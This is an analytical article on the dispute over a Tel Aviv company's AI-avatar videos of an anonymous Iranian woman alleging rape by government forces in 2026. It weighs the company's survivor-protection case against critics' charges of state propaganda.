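# Generative AI for Good and the AI-generated testimonies of Iranian women alleging sexual assault by government forces

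## The videos, the reports about them and what is in dispute

Generative AI for Good is a technology consultancy in Tel Aviv that makes campaign films with generative AI. Its project Hearing Their Voices publishes testimonies by survivors of rape and other sexual violence linked to conflicts. In the videos, an AI avatar, a computer-generated face and body, appears in place of the survivor and speaks words that a person has supplied. In April 2026 the company's work on Iran drew accusations, first on X and then in several news outlets, that it was inventing rape victims to build support for the American and Israeli war on that country.

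The coverage gives a name and a date for only one Iranian testimony, that of a woman identified by the pseudonym Maral. Generative AI for Good and a survivors' group called Iran House released the video on 9 March 2026. Kayhan Life's *‘I Am Not Afraid’* summarises it at some length. Kayhan Life, an English-language site for the Iranian diaspora, opposes the Islamic Republic and is a different publication from Kayhan, the hardline Tehran daily.

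Maral says she was arrested during the January 2026 crackdown, when the Iranian state killed protesters and made mass arrests. A van took her away, and her captors moved the detainees into a room in groups of seven or eight. She expected a beating, but she says the men raped the women in groups, and the assaults went on for a week. She says the men spoke Arabic and included Afghans as well as Iranians. She later came to believe they belonged to the Fatemiyoun, an Afghan Shia militia that Iran's Revolutionary Guards raised to fight in Syria. She recalls the attackers calling the women war booty, and one of them telling a married woman who pleaded with him that she was lawful to him. After her release, Maral attempted suicide twice. Kayhan Life doesn't name the city, the place of detention or the date of arrest, and it mentions no interview of its own with her.

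The organisers told viewers from the start that the face is not hers. Kayhan Life reports that they used what they call ethical generative AI to recreate her appearance while keeping her real voice and words. But in December 2025 The JC (2025), a British Jewish weekly, said the project used synthetic voices (speech generated or converted by AI) to carry the testimony into English while keeping the tone of the original. Leibowitz, in *ElevenLabs partnership with Generative AI for Good launched at United Nations*, written for the company that supplies the voice software, also describes AI-generated voices meant to ensure that the speakers cannot be recognised. Kayhan Life does not specify whether "real voice" means an unaltered recording. It may mean a converted voice that preserves how she speaks, since a woman hiding from her attackers has good reason not to publish a recording of her own.

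Azadeh Afsahi, a psychotherapist in Los Angeles who fled Iran as a child, created Iran House. In Jejune Magazine's interview *Azadeh Afsahi*, she describes remote trauma therapy, legal support and humanitarian aid for people who have been through imprisonment, torture or sexual violence, some of them still inside Iran. Such a group could plausibly put a survivor in touch with filmmakers, though Kayhan Life does not explain how Maral came to the project. Afsahi also opposes the Iranian government. She says that Iranians want it gone, apart from those who benefit from it or have ties to it, and she calls on foreign states to stop making deals with it.

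### The order of events

The accusations made in April combined several events from the previous six months. The dates of those events affect which accusations could be true of whom.

- 2 October 2025: Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto that studies digital surveillance and disinformation, described PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 fake X accounts urging Iranians to revolt. It judged the operator most likely to be an Israeli government body or a subcontractor working closely with one.
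- 9 December 2025: Generative AI for Good launched Hearing Their Voices at an event in Geneva. The co-organisers, according to the concept note, UNITAR's *AI for Peace* (2025), were the Kigali Genocide Memorial and UNITAR itself, the UN's training and research institute. The JC's preview mentioned Druze, Yazidi and Ukrainian women, and no Iranians.
- January 2026: Iranian forces crushed nationwide protests, with the worst killing on 8 and 9 January. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had counted more than 6,000 dead by the end of the month, as KPBS's *Voices from Iran* (2026) reported. By mid-February its figures, which Deseret News (2026) printed, stood at 7,015 verified deaths, 6,508 of them protesters, and 53,552 arrests. It was still reviewing another 11,744 cases.
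- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran. The chair of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran gave that date to the Human Rights Council in UN Geneva's *HRC 61* (2026).
- 9 March 2026: Maral's testimony came out.
- 21 April 2026: An X user, Abier Khatib, posted a clip from one of the company's videos. On the same day President Trump shared a collage of eight Iranian women whom he believed to be facing execution.
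- 22 April 2026: The Canary, a left-wing British news site strongly critical of Israel, published an article on the company.
- 24 April 2026: Al Jazeera, the broadcaster funded by Qatar, put out a video on the subject. By that day Quds News Network's *Exposed* had appeared as well, from a Palestinian outlet that campaigns openly for the Palestinian cause.
- 28 April 2026: Caitlin Johnstone, an Australian commentator who writes against what she calls the US-led empire, took up The Canary's article. Johnstone (2026), in *Three Recent Examples of AI Being Used for Empire Propaganda*, set it beside two unrelated complaints about AI products.

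Citizen Lab published its findings five months before Maral's video existed, so they cannot be about that video. The company's testimony project was running before the crackdown and the 2026 war, so it was not set up for that war. However, Israel had already fought Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and the company added Iran to its list of countries in the second week of the 2026 war.

### The clip and the New York "conference"

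Khatib's post seems to have set off the coverage. *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*, published by the British business news site IBTimes UK, reproduces it in full. Khatib wrote that an "Israeli-linked project" was creating AI portrayals of Iranian "victims" (quotation marks in the original) to stir up support for regime change, and that it had held a conference in New York the week before. Khatib said the clip came from "one of their recent videos".

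IBTimes UK does not identify the woman in the clip or give the number of views, so it is unknown which video it was. It may have been Maral's testimony. It may equally have been another Iranian woman's, since the critics refer to videos and women in the plural, but neither Johnstone nor Quds News Network names a second Iranian woman or gives a second release date. The number of Iranian testimonies the company has published is therefore also unknown.

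The conference is nearly as hard to pin down. "Last week", on 21 April, would mean the middle of April, and no announcement of a New York event by the company at that time has come to light. It did take part in events there a month earlier, around the annual session of the UN Commission on the Status of Women. The commission sat from 9 to 19 March, according to the Iranian human rights magazine Peace Mark. (Iran itself had no seat. A UN council removed it from the commission in December 2022, after the suppression of the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini.)

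Khatib may have meant a day-long meeting that the company organised with Microsoft and three women's and youth organisations. The programme, Luma's *AI for Justice and Safety*, lists the company's founder, Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech, and Afsahi on the same panel, about survivors' testimony and AI. The description fits this meeting badly, because the five sessions dealt with pornography, wartime sexual violence, trafficking, testimony and art, and none had Iran in its title.

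The other candidate is "Voice of Iranian Women: Pathways to Justice and Rights", the session for which the organisers timed the release of Maral's testimony. Kayhan Life announced that her testimony would feature in connection with it. In *Voices of Iranian Women and Other Reflections from CSW70*, DuCharme, a nurse practitioner who attended, recalls Iranian women from the United States and Canada speaking in person, including one who had been shot in the eye at a protest in 2022. She mentions Iran House but does not mention a video or say who hosted the session.

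Israel's mission to the UN may have hosted the session that DuCharme attended, which would matter for the argument over the company's ties. *Israeli UN mission hosts International Women’s Day tribute to Iranian women*, from the pro-Israel news agency JNS, reports that the mission held a side event at UN headquarters after presenting four Iranian women to the press on 9 March. One of them, Raheleh Amiri, lost the sight of an eye when security forces fired pellets at protesters in Kerman in November 2022. Amiri spoke of women whose bodies became a battlefield, and DuCharme recalls almost the same phrase from the session she attended. But Iranian forces injured the eyes of many protesters in 2022, JNS mentions neither Iran House nor the session's title, and neither writer names Generative AI for Good. The similarity is reason to ask the organisers, but it does not establish that the events were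 the same.

Trump's collage added to the confusion, though no one has shown that the company had anything to do with it. In *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, Alimardani (2026), who works at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video as human rights evidence, traced the collage to a post by Eyal Yakoby, an American pro-Israel activist. She found that the pictures were real photographs of real women, retouched with AI. Quds News Network nevertheless opens its article on the company with the collage, and concedes only several paragraphs later that the company may not have been behind it. The article also misspells Yakoby's name and calls him Israeli. IBTimes UK embeds a second post from 21 April, in which the American broadcaster Owen Shroyer asks why "they all" have the same head shot. His question fits a collage of eight portraits much better than a video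 testimony.

### Three separate claims

The accusation that the company makes fake victims for Israel contains three claims that require different evidence, but much of the coverage treats them as one.

Both sides agree that the faces are synthetic. Somech used her critics' word for the technique in 2025, when she told CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, that her company works with "what people refer to as a deep fake". A deepfake is video, image or sound made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds like a real recording of a person or event. Maral's video fits the definition because it looks like a recording of a woman talking, but the woman on the screen does not exist. A real person may still have said the words. A witness can speak through an avatar, much as she might testify from behind a screen in court, and an actor can recite an invented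 story with her own face showing. The word "deepfake" does not settle which of these an audience is watching, and it is harder to say whether the audience can tell.

Some outlets make the much larger claim that the women or their stories are invented, some more firmly than others. Quds News Network introduces its article as being about "entirely imagined women", but then makes the weaker complaint that nobody can independently check the testimonies, which does not show that they are invented. IBTimes UK puts "fake Iranian victims" in its headline, softened by "reportedly", and its only source for the phrase is Khatib's post. Johnstone more carefully writes of "supposedly real women" and argues that people should presume deceit until someone proves otherwise, which is a position about the burden of proof. None of the three offers evidence that Maral does not exist, and Kayhan Life's only evidence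 that she does is the organisers' word.

"Invented" could also mean several things. The woman might not exist. She might be real but wrong about some details, such as her attackers' nationality, or the producers might have changed her truthful account when cutting or translating it. Proof that Iranian forces raped detainees in January would make her story more believable, but it would not show that she told it. If the video were fabricated, that would not be evidence against other women's accounts of the same prisons.

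The last claim is that the videos belong to an Israeli state influence operation, meaning a coordinated effort to shape opinion or behaviour, often by people who hide who they are. Citizen Lab describes PRISONBREAK as an influence operation. IBTimes UK links Generative AI for Good to that network but gives no fact connecting them. Below the headline, the company appears only in Khatib's embedded post, and the article itself is about PRISONBREAK and a separate campaign of fake personas promoting Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. Quds News Network instead bases its argument on the company's staff and Israeli partners. Unlike the fake accounts, the company puts its own name and its founder's on its events. This openness counts against the comparison with PRISONBREAK, but it does not rule out government money or direction, since states also pay for persuasion that goes out under a real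 name.

Whether a government backed the videos and whether the testimonies are true are separate questions. A state could circulate a survivor's true testimony for its own ends, and a private company without government backing could publish a false one. Bank records might show who paid for Maral's video, but not what happened to her in January. The coverage gave readers little chance to separate the two questions. By the evening of 24 April, the story had reached Mumsnet, a British parents' forum. There, in *AI firm in Israel uses deepfake rape survivor videos*, 5to5 (2026) linked to The Canary, Al Jazeera and a copy of the IBTimes UK article on MSN, and asked where one could still go for real news.

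## The company's case: protecting survivors who cannot show their faces

Before she founded Generative AI for Good, Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech worked at Drive TLV, an innovation centre for transport technology. Through that job she came into contact with D-ID, a company whose software turns still photographs into videos of people talking. Around the same time she met a woman who had survived her husband's attempt to kill her and had told her story to the Israeli public. In *How generative AI can be used to create social impact*, Mlamdovsky Somech recalls asking herself what the women who hadn't survived would say if anyone could hear them. She quit her job and, with D-ID and an advertising agency, made a campaign called "Listen to My Voice".

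The campaign came out in November 2021, for the international day against violence towards women, with videos of five Israeli women whose partners had murdered them. D-ID animated photographs of the women, and actresses spoke their lines. *'I was murdered'* (Williams, 2021), a Reuters report, describes the video of Michal Sela. In it, Sela gives her name, says that her husband, Eliran Malul, murdered her in 2019, and urges women who fear a jealous partner to confide in someone close and in an expert before they leave him. A court had convicted Malul the month before the campaign came out. Sela's sister, Lili Ben Ami, told Israeli television that she burst into tears when she saw the video. She had approved it, as other relatives had approved theirs.

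By her own count, Mlamdovsky Somech reached ten million views in three days, and almost 100 municipal leaders backed the campaign. She also writes that it saved lives. Her evidence is about 1,000 clicks on helpline numbers and a risk questionnaire, together with urgent messages from young women and teenagers. That makes it plausible that someone got help in time, but it doesn't show that anyone did. (Williams mentions a 10 per cent rise in calls to a government helpline in 2021, but the ministry had reported the rise by the time the campaign appeared, so the videos can't have caused it.)

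The size of the audience mattered most for the company's later work. Mlamdovsky Somech told the Israeli news site ynet, as quoted by Quds News Network, that her team had seen "firsthand how technology can be used to create empathy". *The Ethical Implications of Prosocial Synthetic Resuscitation* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of viewers' comments, partly supports her claim. Most of the comments supported using deepfakes for such a cause, and the videos' realism created emotional connections. But the realism also left some viewers with basic misunderstandings of the technology, even though the speakers said they were dead, a clear sign that the videos were synthetic.

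### From murdered women to living witnesses

Mlamdovsky Somech later made projects about human trafficking and the memory of the Holocaust. Her collaborators included Meta, Microsoft and March of the Living, an organisation that takes groups to the sites of Nazi camps in Poland, according to a Jerusalem Post article written in cooperation with the company. After the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, she also campaigned for the release of the hostages in Gaza. In her 2025 interview with CTech, she described a project about two children in captivity, made in English and German, and said "we were their voice". The children were alive and the public knew who they were, but they could not speak for themselves.

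In the same interview she called deepfake technology "dangerous and risky" and said her company used it "for doing good". She told CTech that audiences must know exactly what AI has made and what is real. The organisers of Maral's testimony followed that rule at least for the face, which they disclosed was synthetic. She also mentioned a new project on gender-based violence in conflict, including the attacks of 7 October. This was probably Hearing Their Voices, which she launched that December.

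That history helps explain why the company could present the Iranian videos as a continuation of its earlier work, and why its critics, who point to Mlamdovsky Somech's statements about Israel's information war, saw them differently. The company's work on violence against women goes back to 2021. But by the time of the Iranian videos, it had also spent two years making the case for Israel, and Mlamdovsky Somech named only one conflict when she described the new project.

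### Who takes part in Hearing Their Voices

The JC reported before the launch that the films combine footage from conflict areas with testimony from men, women and children. Mlamdovsky Somech spoke then of survivors from Syria, Sudan and Ethiopia. By March 2026, Kayhan Life listed the countries covered as Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Israel, Rwanda and Iran. Sudan and Ethiopia, which are missing from the later list, may have been examples of where survivors might come from, or the company may not have finished those films.

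Survivors can reach the project through the company's website, which The JC said would offer information about support and a way to share their stories. They can also come through one of the women's organisations and charities that work with the company, just as non-profit groups earlier put the makers of "Listen to My Voice" in touch with the families.

Much less is public about how survivors give their consent. The usual benchmark is the Murad Code, which sets minimum standards for people who gather and use accounts of sexual violence in conflict. IICI's *In Our Own Words* (2026), a companion to the code, collects survivors' own views on what helps them open up and what silences them. It is meant for anyone who investigates, reports on or otherwise uses such accounts, which includes a company filming testimonies. Mlamdovsky Somech told The JC that her company works in a "sensitive, professional,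 and responsible way", and UNITAR's concept note for the launch describes the approach as ethical and centred on survivors. Neither account explains who interviews the survivors, whether they approve the finished film, or whether they can have it taken down later. For children, there is also the question of who consents on their behalf. The company may have good answers, but survivors deciding whether to trust it would want to hear them, as would viewers.

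### The Geneva launch and what the partners did

According to UNITAR's programme for the launch at the UN's Geneva headquarters, its peace director was to give the opening remarks and the director of the Kigali Genocide Memorial, the co-organiser, was to give the closing remarks. The memorial commemorates the victims of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. Sheikh Muafak Tarif, a Druze spiritual leader, was to give the keynote. The panel included Céline Bardet, founder of We are NOT Weapons of War, a group that campaigns against rape in conflict.

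WoPAI (2025), a women's organisation that co-sponsored the event, afterwards named 26 other co-sponsors, including Microsoft, ElevenLabs, Save Ukraine and the Swedish Women's Lobby. Most of them seem to have lent their names to an event about AI and sexual violence rather than helped make the films. Some speakers also had their own concerns. The Embassy of Rwanda in Switzerland reported in *Rwanda Participates in AI for Peace Event on Conflict-Related Sexual Violence* that Rwanda's ambassador recalled the rapes of 1994 and drew attention to the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group that her government regards as a continuing threat.

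ElevenLabs had a larger part, giving the project free access to its voice technology through a programme for non-profit groups. Leibowitz, who runs that programme, writes that the technology is designed to preserve meaning and not to alter it. This describes how the software treats any words a customer enters, whether they are a survivor's testimony or an actor's script.

None of these partnerships shows that a particular testimony is true. UNITAR trains people, and a separate UN fact-finding mission investigates abuses in Iran. The concept note by UNITAR and its co-organisers lists speeches, objectives and expected outcomes such as greater awareness of wartime sexual violence, but it assigns nobody to check what the survivors say. The launch also took place a month before the January 2026 crackdown, so the partners in Geneva can't have endorsed Maral's account of it.

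### The argument for a synthetic face

The makers argue that survivors would be in danger if they showed their faces. A woman who accuses soldiers or militiamen of rape may have to go on living where they hold power, among relatives or neighbours who blame her for what the men did. Mlamdovsky Somech told The JC that stigma, fear of punishment and sometimes shame keep survivors quiet. Physicians for Human Rights, which documents abuses through medical and forensic work and has no stake in her project, built a voice-altering system for survivors who testify in legal proceedings. Its *ViVoMo Fact Sheet* (2025) gives similar reasons: fear of retaliation, stigma and the trauma of retelling. Maral had even more reason to be afraid, because the government whose forces she accuses was still in power when the video came out.

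Blurring a survivor's face or showing her in silhouette also hides her expression, which may make it harder for viewers to feel for her. Mlamdovsky Somech told Kayhan Life that ethical AI "serves two purposes at once", but Kayhan Life prints only the first, which is to give survivors a safe and anonymous way to share their experiences. The second is presumably the effect on the audience. An avatar is meant to serve both purposes by giving viewers an expressive face to watch without revealing the survivor's own face to men who might come looking for her.

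Tatiana Kotlyarenko, a specialist in human trafficking and violence against women, supports the project mainly because it might reach many people. She told The JC that the medical and psychological help available is a "drop in the bucket", that many victims can't get to where it is offered, and that men and boys may have even fewer services and face greater stigma. She hopes that AI will let survivors come forward in confidence, "put a face to trauma" and push governments to act against a crime that usually goes unpunished. The JC adds that 676 million women and girls live within 50 kilometres of a deadly conflict. That figure counts people at risk, not victims, but the need is clearly large. Kotlyarenko hosted the Geneva event with Mlamdovsky Somech, according to its Luma page, and the programme listed her as the panel's moderator, so she is not an outside assessor.

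The claim about sympathy has the least evidence. The makers cite the success of "Listen to My Voice", but that campaign had other advantages, including photographs of real women and families who spoke to the press. Measuring how much the face itself contributes would require showing one audience a testimony with an avatar and another audience the same testimony in silhouette, and the makers have offered no such comparison. Their argument doesn't depend entirely on this claim, because a survivor may want to be seen as a person rather than a silhouette whatever the effect on viewers, and Mlamdovsky Somech speaks of women reclaiming their voices.

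### After the accusations

Generative AI for Good, Iran House and ElevenLabs do not appear to have replied directly to the accusations of April 2026. IBTimes UK, Quds News Network and Johnstone print no comment from any of them and don't mention asking for one. ElevenLabs has not taken down its article promoting the project or added anything to it about the dispute.

Mlamdovsky Somech came closest to answering her critics on 27 April, five days after The Canary's article, at a women's conference in Israel. She was on a panel largely about the sexual violence of 7 October. ynet's *Oct. 7 sexual violence was ‘not random, but a real strategy’* quotes her as saying that the words and the testimony are real, that "sometimes the voice is real", and that only the face comes from AI. She added that there was "no other way" to let these women speak without endangering them. The article mentions neither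 Iran nor her critics, so she may have been giving her standard description of the project.

She claims less about the voice than the company did earlier. The Canary, in a passage Johnstone reproduces, quoted the company as saying it helps survivors testify "in their real voice". If the voice is real only sometimes, then AI has changed or replaced it as well as the face in some of the films, and viewers who were promised a real voice ought to know which ones.

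Sawsan Kheir, a University of Haifa researcher who also spoke at the conference, gave the claim about danger some support. She spoke about Suwayda in southern Syria, where testimony about rapes has recently begun to emerge, and said that speaking about such things is almost impossible in a very conservative society, according to ynet.

"No other way" is wrong as a general statement. The system that Physicians for Human Rights developed makes a speaker's voice unrecognisable but keeps her words audible, and a court can combine it with a booth that hides her. Survivors can also give their accounts without being filmed. OSRSG-SVC's *In Their Own Words* (2021), from the office of the UN envoy on sexual violence in conflict, collects more than 150 testimonies by survivors and the people who care for them. Even showing a face doesn't require AI, because an actress could speak the words on camera,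 much as actresses voiced the five murdered women. Mlamdovsky Somech can fairly claim only that an avatar lets a survivor address a mass audience with a human-looking face while nobody, not even an actress, has to show her own.

### What the audience could check in 2021 and cannot check now

"Listen to My Voice" is the company's best evidence that it can handle such material responsibly. The comparison with Hearing Their Voices is less helpful than it seems, because the projects differ in which parts are real and which are artificial. Michal Sela never spoke the words in her video, which someone wrote after her death. But she was a real person, a court had convicted her killer, and her sister had seen the film and could have objected publicly if it misrepresented her. A viewer could have settled most doubts by looking up the case.

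Maral's words are supposed to be her own, so if the organisers' description is accurate, her testimony is more authentic than anything in the 2021 campaign. But the audience can't look up who she is, and no relative can publicly confirm or correct the account without exposing her. The two children held in Gaza belong with the earlier cases, since the public knew that they existed and were captives.

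Anonymous testimony is hard for an audience to verify whether or not a film-maker uses AI. Newspapers and human rights groups often publish accounts from unnamed witnesses, and readers believe them largely because somebody with a reputation to lose has met the witness and can explain how they tested the story. The company has built its reputation on making films that move people and working with bereaved families whose losses were already on the public record, which takes different skills from establishing whether an unknown woman's account is true.

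How much this matters depends on what the films are for. Kotlyarenko mostly talks about awareness and political pressure, and a campaign film can raise awareness of a crime without proving any single instance of it. Leibowitz goes further, writing that the international community loses "essential evidence" when survivors can't share their testimonies, and that the project can strengthen documentation. Evidence has to withstand hostile scrutiny, so someone would have had to check Maral's testimony behind the scenes. Azadeh Afsahi, the therapist behind Iran House, would be an obvious person to have done at least part of that. Kayhan Life quotes her on why people must acknowledge such stories, but not on how she or anyone else checked this one.

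## The critics' case: wartime propaganda that nobody can check

The critics' best point is that no one has publicly explained how Maral's account was checked, but they write more about the people behind the video than about what she says in it.

Johnstone quotes two paragraphs from The Canary's article of 22 April. In the first, The Canary suggests that when the company claims to use deepfakes for positive ends, it means helping a war on Iran that The Canary calls illegal. In the second, The Canary responds to the company's promise to protect survivors by writing that Israel and its "mouthpieces" used false allegations of rape and other atrocities on 7 October 2023 to justify genocide in Gaza. Johnstone also summarises The Canary's findings about three of the company's staff: a creative director who has promoted accounts of mass rape on 7 October, a marketing manager who served in a military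 unit called the "Psychotechnical Headquarter", and the founder, Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech, who once called AI a secret weapon.

The Canary's findings bear on whether to trust the company, and they vary a good deal in how much they prove even about that. They are not evidence about Maral. Evidence that someone invented her could include an actress who recognised her own lines, a draft script, or a detail that could not be true of an Iranian prison in January 2026.

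The military unit is the critics' weakest evidence. Psychotechnical staff in the Israeli army interview and test conscripts to decide which jobs suit them, though the unit's name suggests psychological warfare. Quds News Network also mentions the unit without explaining what it does. Israel drafts most of its Jewish citizens, including women, so almost any company in Tel Aviv employs former soldiers.

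### "Entirely imagined women"

Quds News Network claims that the women are "entirely imagined", but it offers no proof and names no woman it found to be fictional. It also makes a weaker complaint that nobody can check the testimonies, first about all of them and then, a few sentences later, only about "many". The later wording implies that some have evidence anyone could verify, but Quds doesn't say which.

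Opposition activists abroad and Iran's judiciary both rejected the claim that the eight prisoners in President Trump's collage faced execution. Quds asks where that story "and other similar stories" came from if even enemies agree that it was false. It attributes them to a coordinated strategy that uses AI, and gives Generative AI for Good as the example. But Alimardani established that the prisoners are real, and the activists and the judiciary were disputing only what would happen to them. People can make false claims about executions without AI, and a false claim about eight named prisoners doesn't show that another, anonymous woman is made up.

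Quds makes a better point when it complains that the films mix authentic footage with synthetic elements, which makes the whole look credible. The JC, a friendly source, had described the same mixture. Real footage of a crackdown can make a narrator's claims more believable, although a clip of police firing into a crowd is no evidence of what happened later in a locked room. This is also true of ordinary documentaries, but it matters more when the speaker has no visible face and no checkable name, because the footage may then be the only thing on screen that a viewer can recognise as real.

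Quds also reports that NATO discussions on cognitive warfare, the contest to influence what people believe, featured one of the company's projects as a "good deepfake". This was probably "Listen to My Voice", the films about murdered Israeli women, which The Jerusalem Post says reached NATO. If so, NATO was interested in how well the method moves people. Critics can reasonably find that unsettling, but those films were about five women whose deaths were on the public record.

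### What the founder has said about AI and war

The most damaging quotation for the company is Mlamdovsky Somech's "Artificial intelligence is a secret weapon of ours". Johnstone dates it to early 2024 but doesn't name the interview. Johnstone only paraphrases what follows, about bolstering the military's efforts online and on the ground, so it is unclear whether Mlamdovsky Somech meant her own films, the many Israeli volunteers using AI at the time, or the army.

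In *Generative AI called up for duty*, an article apparently from the first weeks of the Gaza war, Mlamdovsky Somech calls people's consciousness a battleground on which "we all become soldiers and fighters", and calls AI a key tool in the war over narratives. Most of the article surveys other people's projects. Some used face recognition to look for the missing, some made calming videos for children, and others worked on making Israel's case abroad, which Israelis call public diplomacy.

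One of those projects was Iron Lions, a website that employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs built to record accounts of the war and translate them into English. At first only organisations engaged in advocacy could use the collection, including the army spokesperson's unit and the foreign ministry. Later the site opened dozens of the accounts to the public, and a lawyer for hostages and their families planned to use material from it in The Hague. Mlamdovsky Somech did not run Iron Lions, but she evidently saw nothing odd in the same testimony serving as a historical record, legal evidence and material for a government at war. Someone who thinks that way could publish a true account from Iran and regard its usefulness to Israel as an added benefit.

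The critics overlooked a detail in the same article that is more awkward for her than the phrases they quote. Near the beginning, she condemns people who spread deepfakes of leaders and celebrities making statements. Later, she praises a volunteer who made a "personal" video message from the singer Taylor Swift for a girl whose fifteenth birthday fell on 7 October. She puts "personal" in quotation marks but doesn't say whether the girl knew the message was fake. Making it for a frightened child was kind, and very different from inventing a rape, but her praise suggests that in 2023 she judged a fake largely by its purpose. By 2025 she was telling CTech that audiences must know exactly what is fake, which is a stricter rule and the right one for testimony.

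Quds News Network relies more on an opinion piece Mlamdovsky Somech wrote for Calcalist, and treats it unfairly. It reports that she quotes George Orwell's line about controlling the past and asks what would happen if someone could rewrite history at the touch of a button. Readers could easily think she wants to do this. The English version, *Generative AI*, uses both to open a warning, then describes propaganda by Iran, Russia and China, and a report by UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress on the danger that AI poses to the memory of the Holocaust. Quds also writes that the company's leadership treats misinformation "not as a threat" but as a field in which states must compete. But she calls disinformation an existential threat to Israel, and asks for regulation, tools to detect fakes and lessons in spotting them.

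She did, however, use the phrase "positive narratives", and the context doesn't make it harmless. She writes that technology, used wisely, can counter incitement against Israel, generate positive narratives and monitor hostile content. She also calls generative AI "both a shield and a sword" for the country. The shield would be detecting fakes and teaching people about them. She never explains what the sword is, so readers who already distrust her can easily supply their own interpretation.

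Her remarks in JNS's *New AI tools emerge to combat antisemitism* also lend support to both sides. She complained that AI systems were already producing profiles of Holocaust survivors with completely inaccurate information, and wanted archives digitised to preserve the real record. It would be strange, though not impossible, for someone with that worry to start inventing survivors herself. In the same interview she compared the fight against antisemitism to David and Goliath, saying "We are only 15 million Jews around the world, versus 2 billion Muslims". She also mentioned the far right and other antisemites. The comparison puts every Muslim on Goliath's side, which is alarming from someone who asks women from Iran, Syria and Iraq to trust her with their stories.

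The critics are right that she regards public opinion as a front in Israel's wars and her own skills as useful there. The most direct concern this raises is how the project selects its subjects. Palestinians are missing from Kayhan Life's list of the places that Hearing Their Voices covers, although a UN commission of inquiry concluded in March 2025 that Israel had systematically used sexual and other gender-based violence against them. The list may be incomplete, and no small company can film everyone. But if the project keeps leaving out the victims of its own country's forces, "propaganda" will be a fair word for its choice of subjects, even if each woman in the films is telling the truth.

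### The comparison with 7 October

The Canary and Johnstone both cite rape allegations about the Hamas-led attack of 2023 as a precedent. The Canary claims that Israel used false allegations of rape, while Johnstone refers more broadly to "the discredited narrative about mass rapes". The UN's findings support part of The Canary's claim and contradict most of Johnstone's.

Pramila Patten, the UN envoy on sexual violence in conflict, took a team to Israel in early 2024 and published its findings that March. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that attackers had committed rape and gang rape in at least three places: the Nova music festival site and its surroundings, Route 232, and Kibbutz Re'im. It also found clear and convincing information that captors had sexually abused some of the hostages in Gaza. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The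 team met no survivor of sexual violence committed on the day of the attack. It could not determine which armed group was responsible or how widespread the crimes were, so it left open whether "mass rapes" took place.

The same team rejected two well-known allegations from Kibbutz Be'eri as unfounded. One was that attackers had cut open a pregnant woman and stabbed her unborn child. That story had already circulated widely, and people who repeated it as fact were making an untrue claim about a real massacre.

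In June 2024 a separate UN commission of inquiry reported signs of sexual violence against women and men at several of the sites. It had read testimonies about rape obtained by journalists and the Israeli police but could not verify them independently. It blamed a lack of access to victims, witnesses and crime scenes, and obstruction by the Israeli authorities. It also discarded some allegations as false, inaccurate or at odds with other evidence. In August 2025 the UN Secretary-General added Hamas to his annual list of parties credibly suspected of patterns of rape or other sexual violence in war.

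The UN team that examined accounts from 7 October supported those about the festival site and the hostages but rejected the one about the pregnant woman in Be'eri. It reached those findings by visiting the places, looking at thousands of photographs and questioning people who had been there. An outsider who has only the published account of Maral's testimony cannot check it this way, because it gives no place or date to start from. The precedent is a good reason to want a story like hers checked before repeating it, but it does not show whether her story is true.

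### Who should have to prove what

Johnstone concludes that an Israeli company's AI videos of anonymous Iranian women accusing their government of sexual abuse "should obviously be considered a deceitful propaganda operation until proven otherwise". She argues that the line between protecting real victims and faking atrocities is "far too nebulous to be taken seriously", and that the people drawing it are "wildly biased Israelis". She calls her three examples of AI propaganda, these videos included, ham-fisted and too obvious to do much damage, but she worries about what will come once the technology improves. Quds, by contrast, describes a "global deepfake misinformation campaign" in its headline.

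Her case could be stronger than she makes it. Countries at war, and people who want them to go to war, have a long record of circulating atrocity stories that nobody could check in time. In October 1990 a fifteen-year-old known only as Nayirah told a group of US Congress members that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in Kuwait and leave them to die. The organisers said they withheld her surname to protect her family, but her anonymity also protected the people who told the story from scrutiny while it was useful to them. In January 1992, long after the war, the journalist John MacArthur revealed in the New York Times that her father was Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. A public relations firm working for a group funded by the Kuwaiti government had helped prepare her appearance, and later investigators found no good evidence for the story.

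According to IBTimes UK, the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker found that one fake account in an Israeli-funded campaign posed as an Iranian woman and ran a Telegram group where real Iranian women could share their stories "in a safe space". In the same week as the accusations against Generative AI for Good, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) described websites built by a team under Brad Parscale, Trump's former campaign manager, in the hope that chatbots would absorb their material. Neither report connects Generative AI for Good to these efforts, but a viewer who knew about them in April 2026 had good reason to be wary of an emotional video on Iran from Tel Aviv.

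The reasons for wariness don't justify Johnstone's presumption, because the company's motives would lead it to publish a true story as readily as a false one. Even if its only aim were to blacken the Iranian government, it might well have found a willing witness, since tens of thousands of people were arrested in January and a partner organisation treats survivors. Inventing a witness would have been quicker, but a real one carries less risk of exposure. The company's motive therefore does little to show whether the story is true. The timing doesn't settle the question either. Maral's testimony came out in the second week of a war, which looks suspicious, but it also came out for the annual UN meeting on women's rights, which takes place every March.

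Nationality is a worse guide still. The reporters who exposed the fake accounts promoting Reza Pahlavi were Israelis working for Israeli newspapers.

The "nebulous" line is clear in itself, since either a woman gave this account of her own experience or she did not. Viewers can't easily tell which, but Johnstone treats that difficulty as a reason to dismiss the whole practice. Yavuz and Vermeulen (2026) describe this habit more generally in *Generative artificial intelligence for human rights*. They accept that people have used deepfakes maliciously, with sexual abuse among the first such uses, but argue that journalists and academics have focused so heavily on misuse that the technology now seems to be only a threat to human rights. Their argument is a reason not to treat the use of an avatar as a sign of deception, though it doesn't show that any particular film is authentic.

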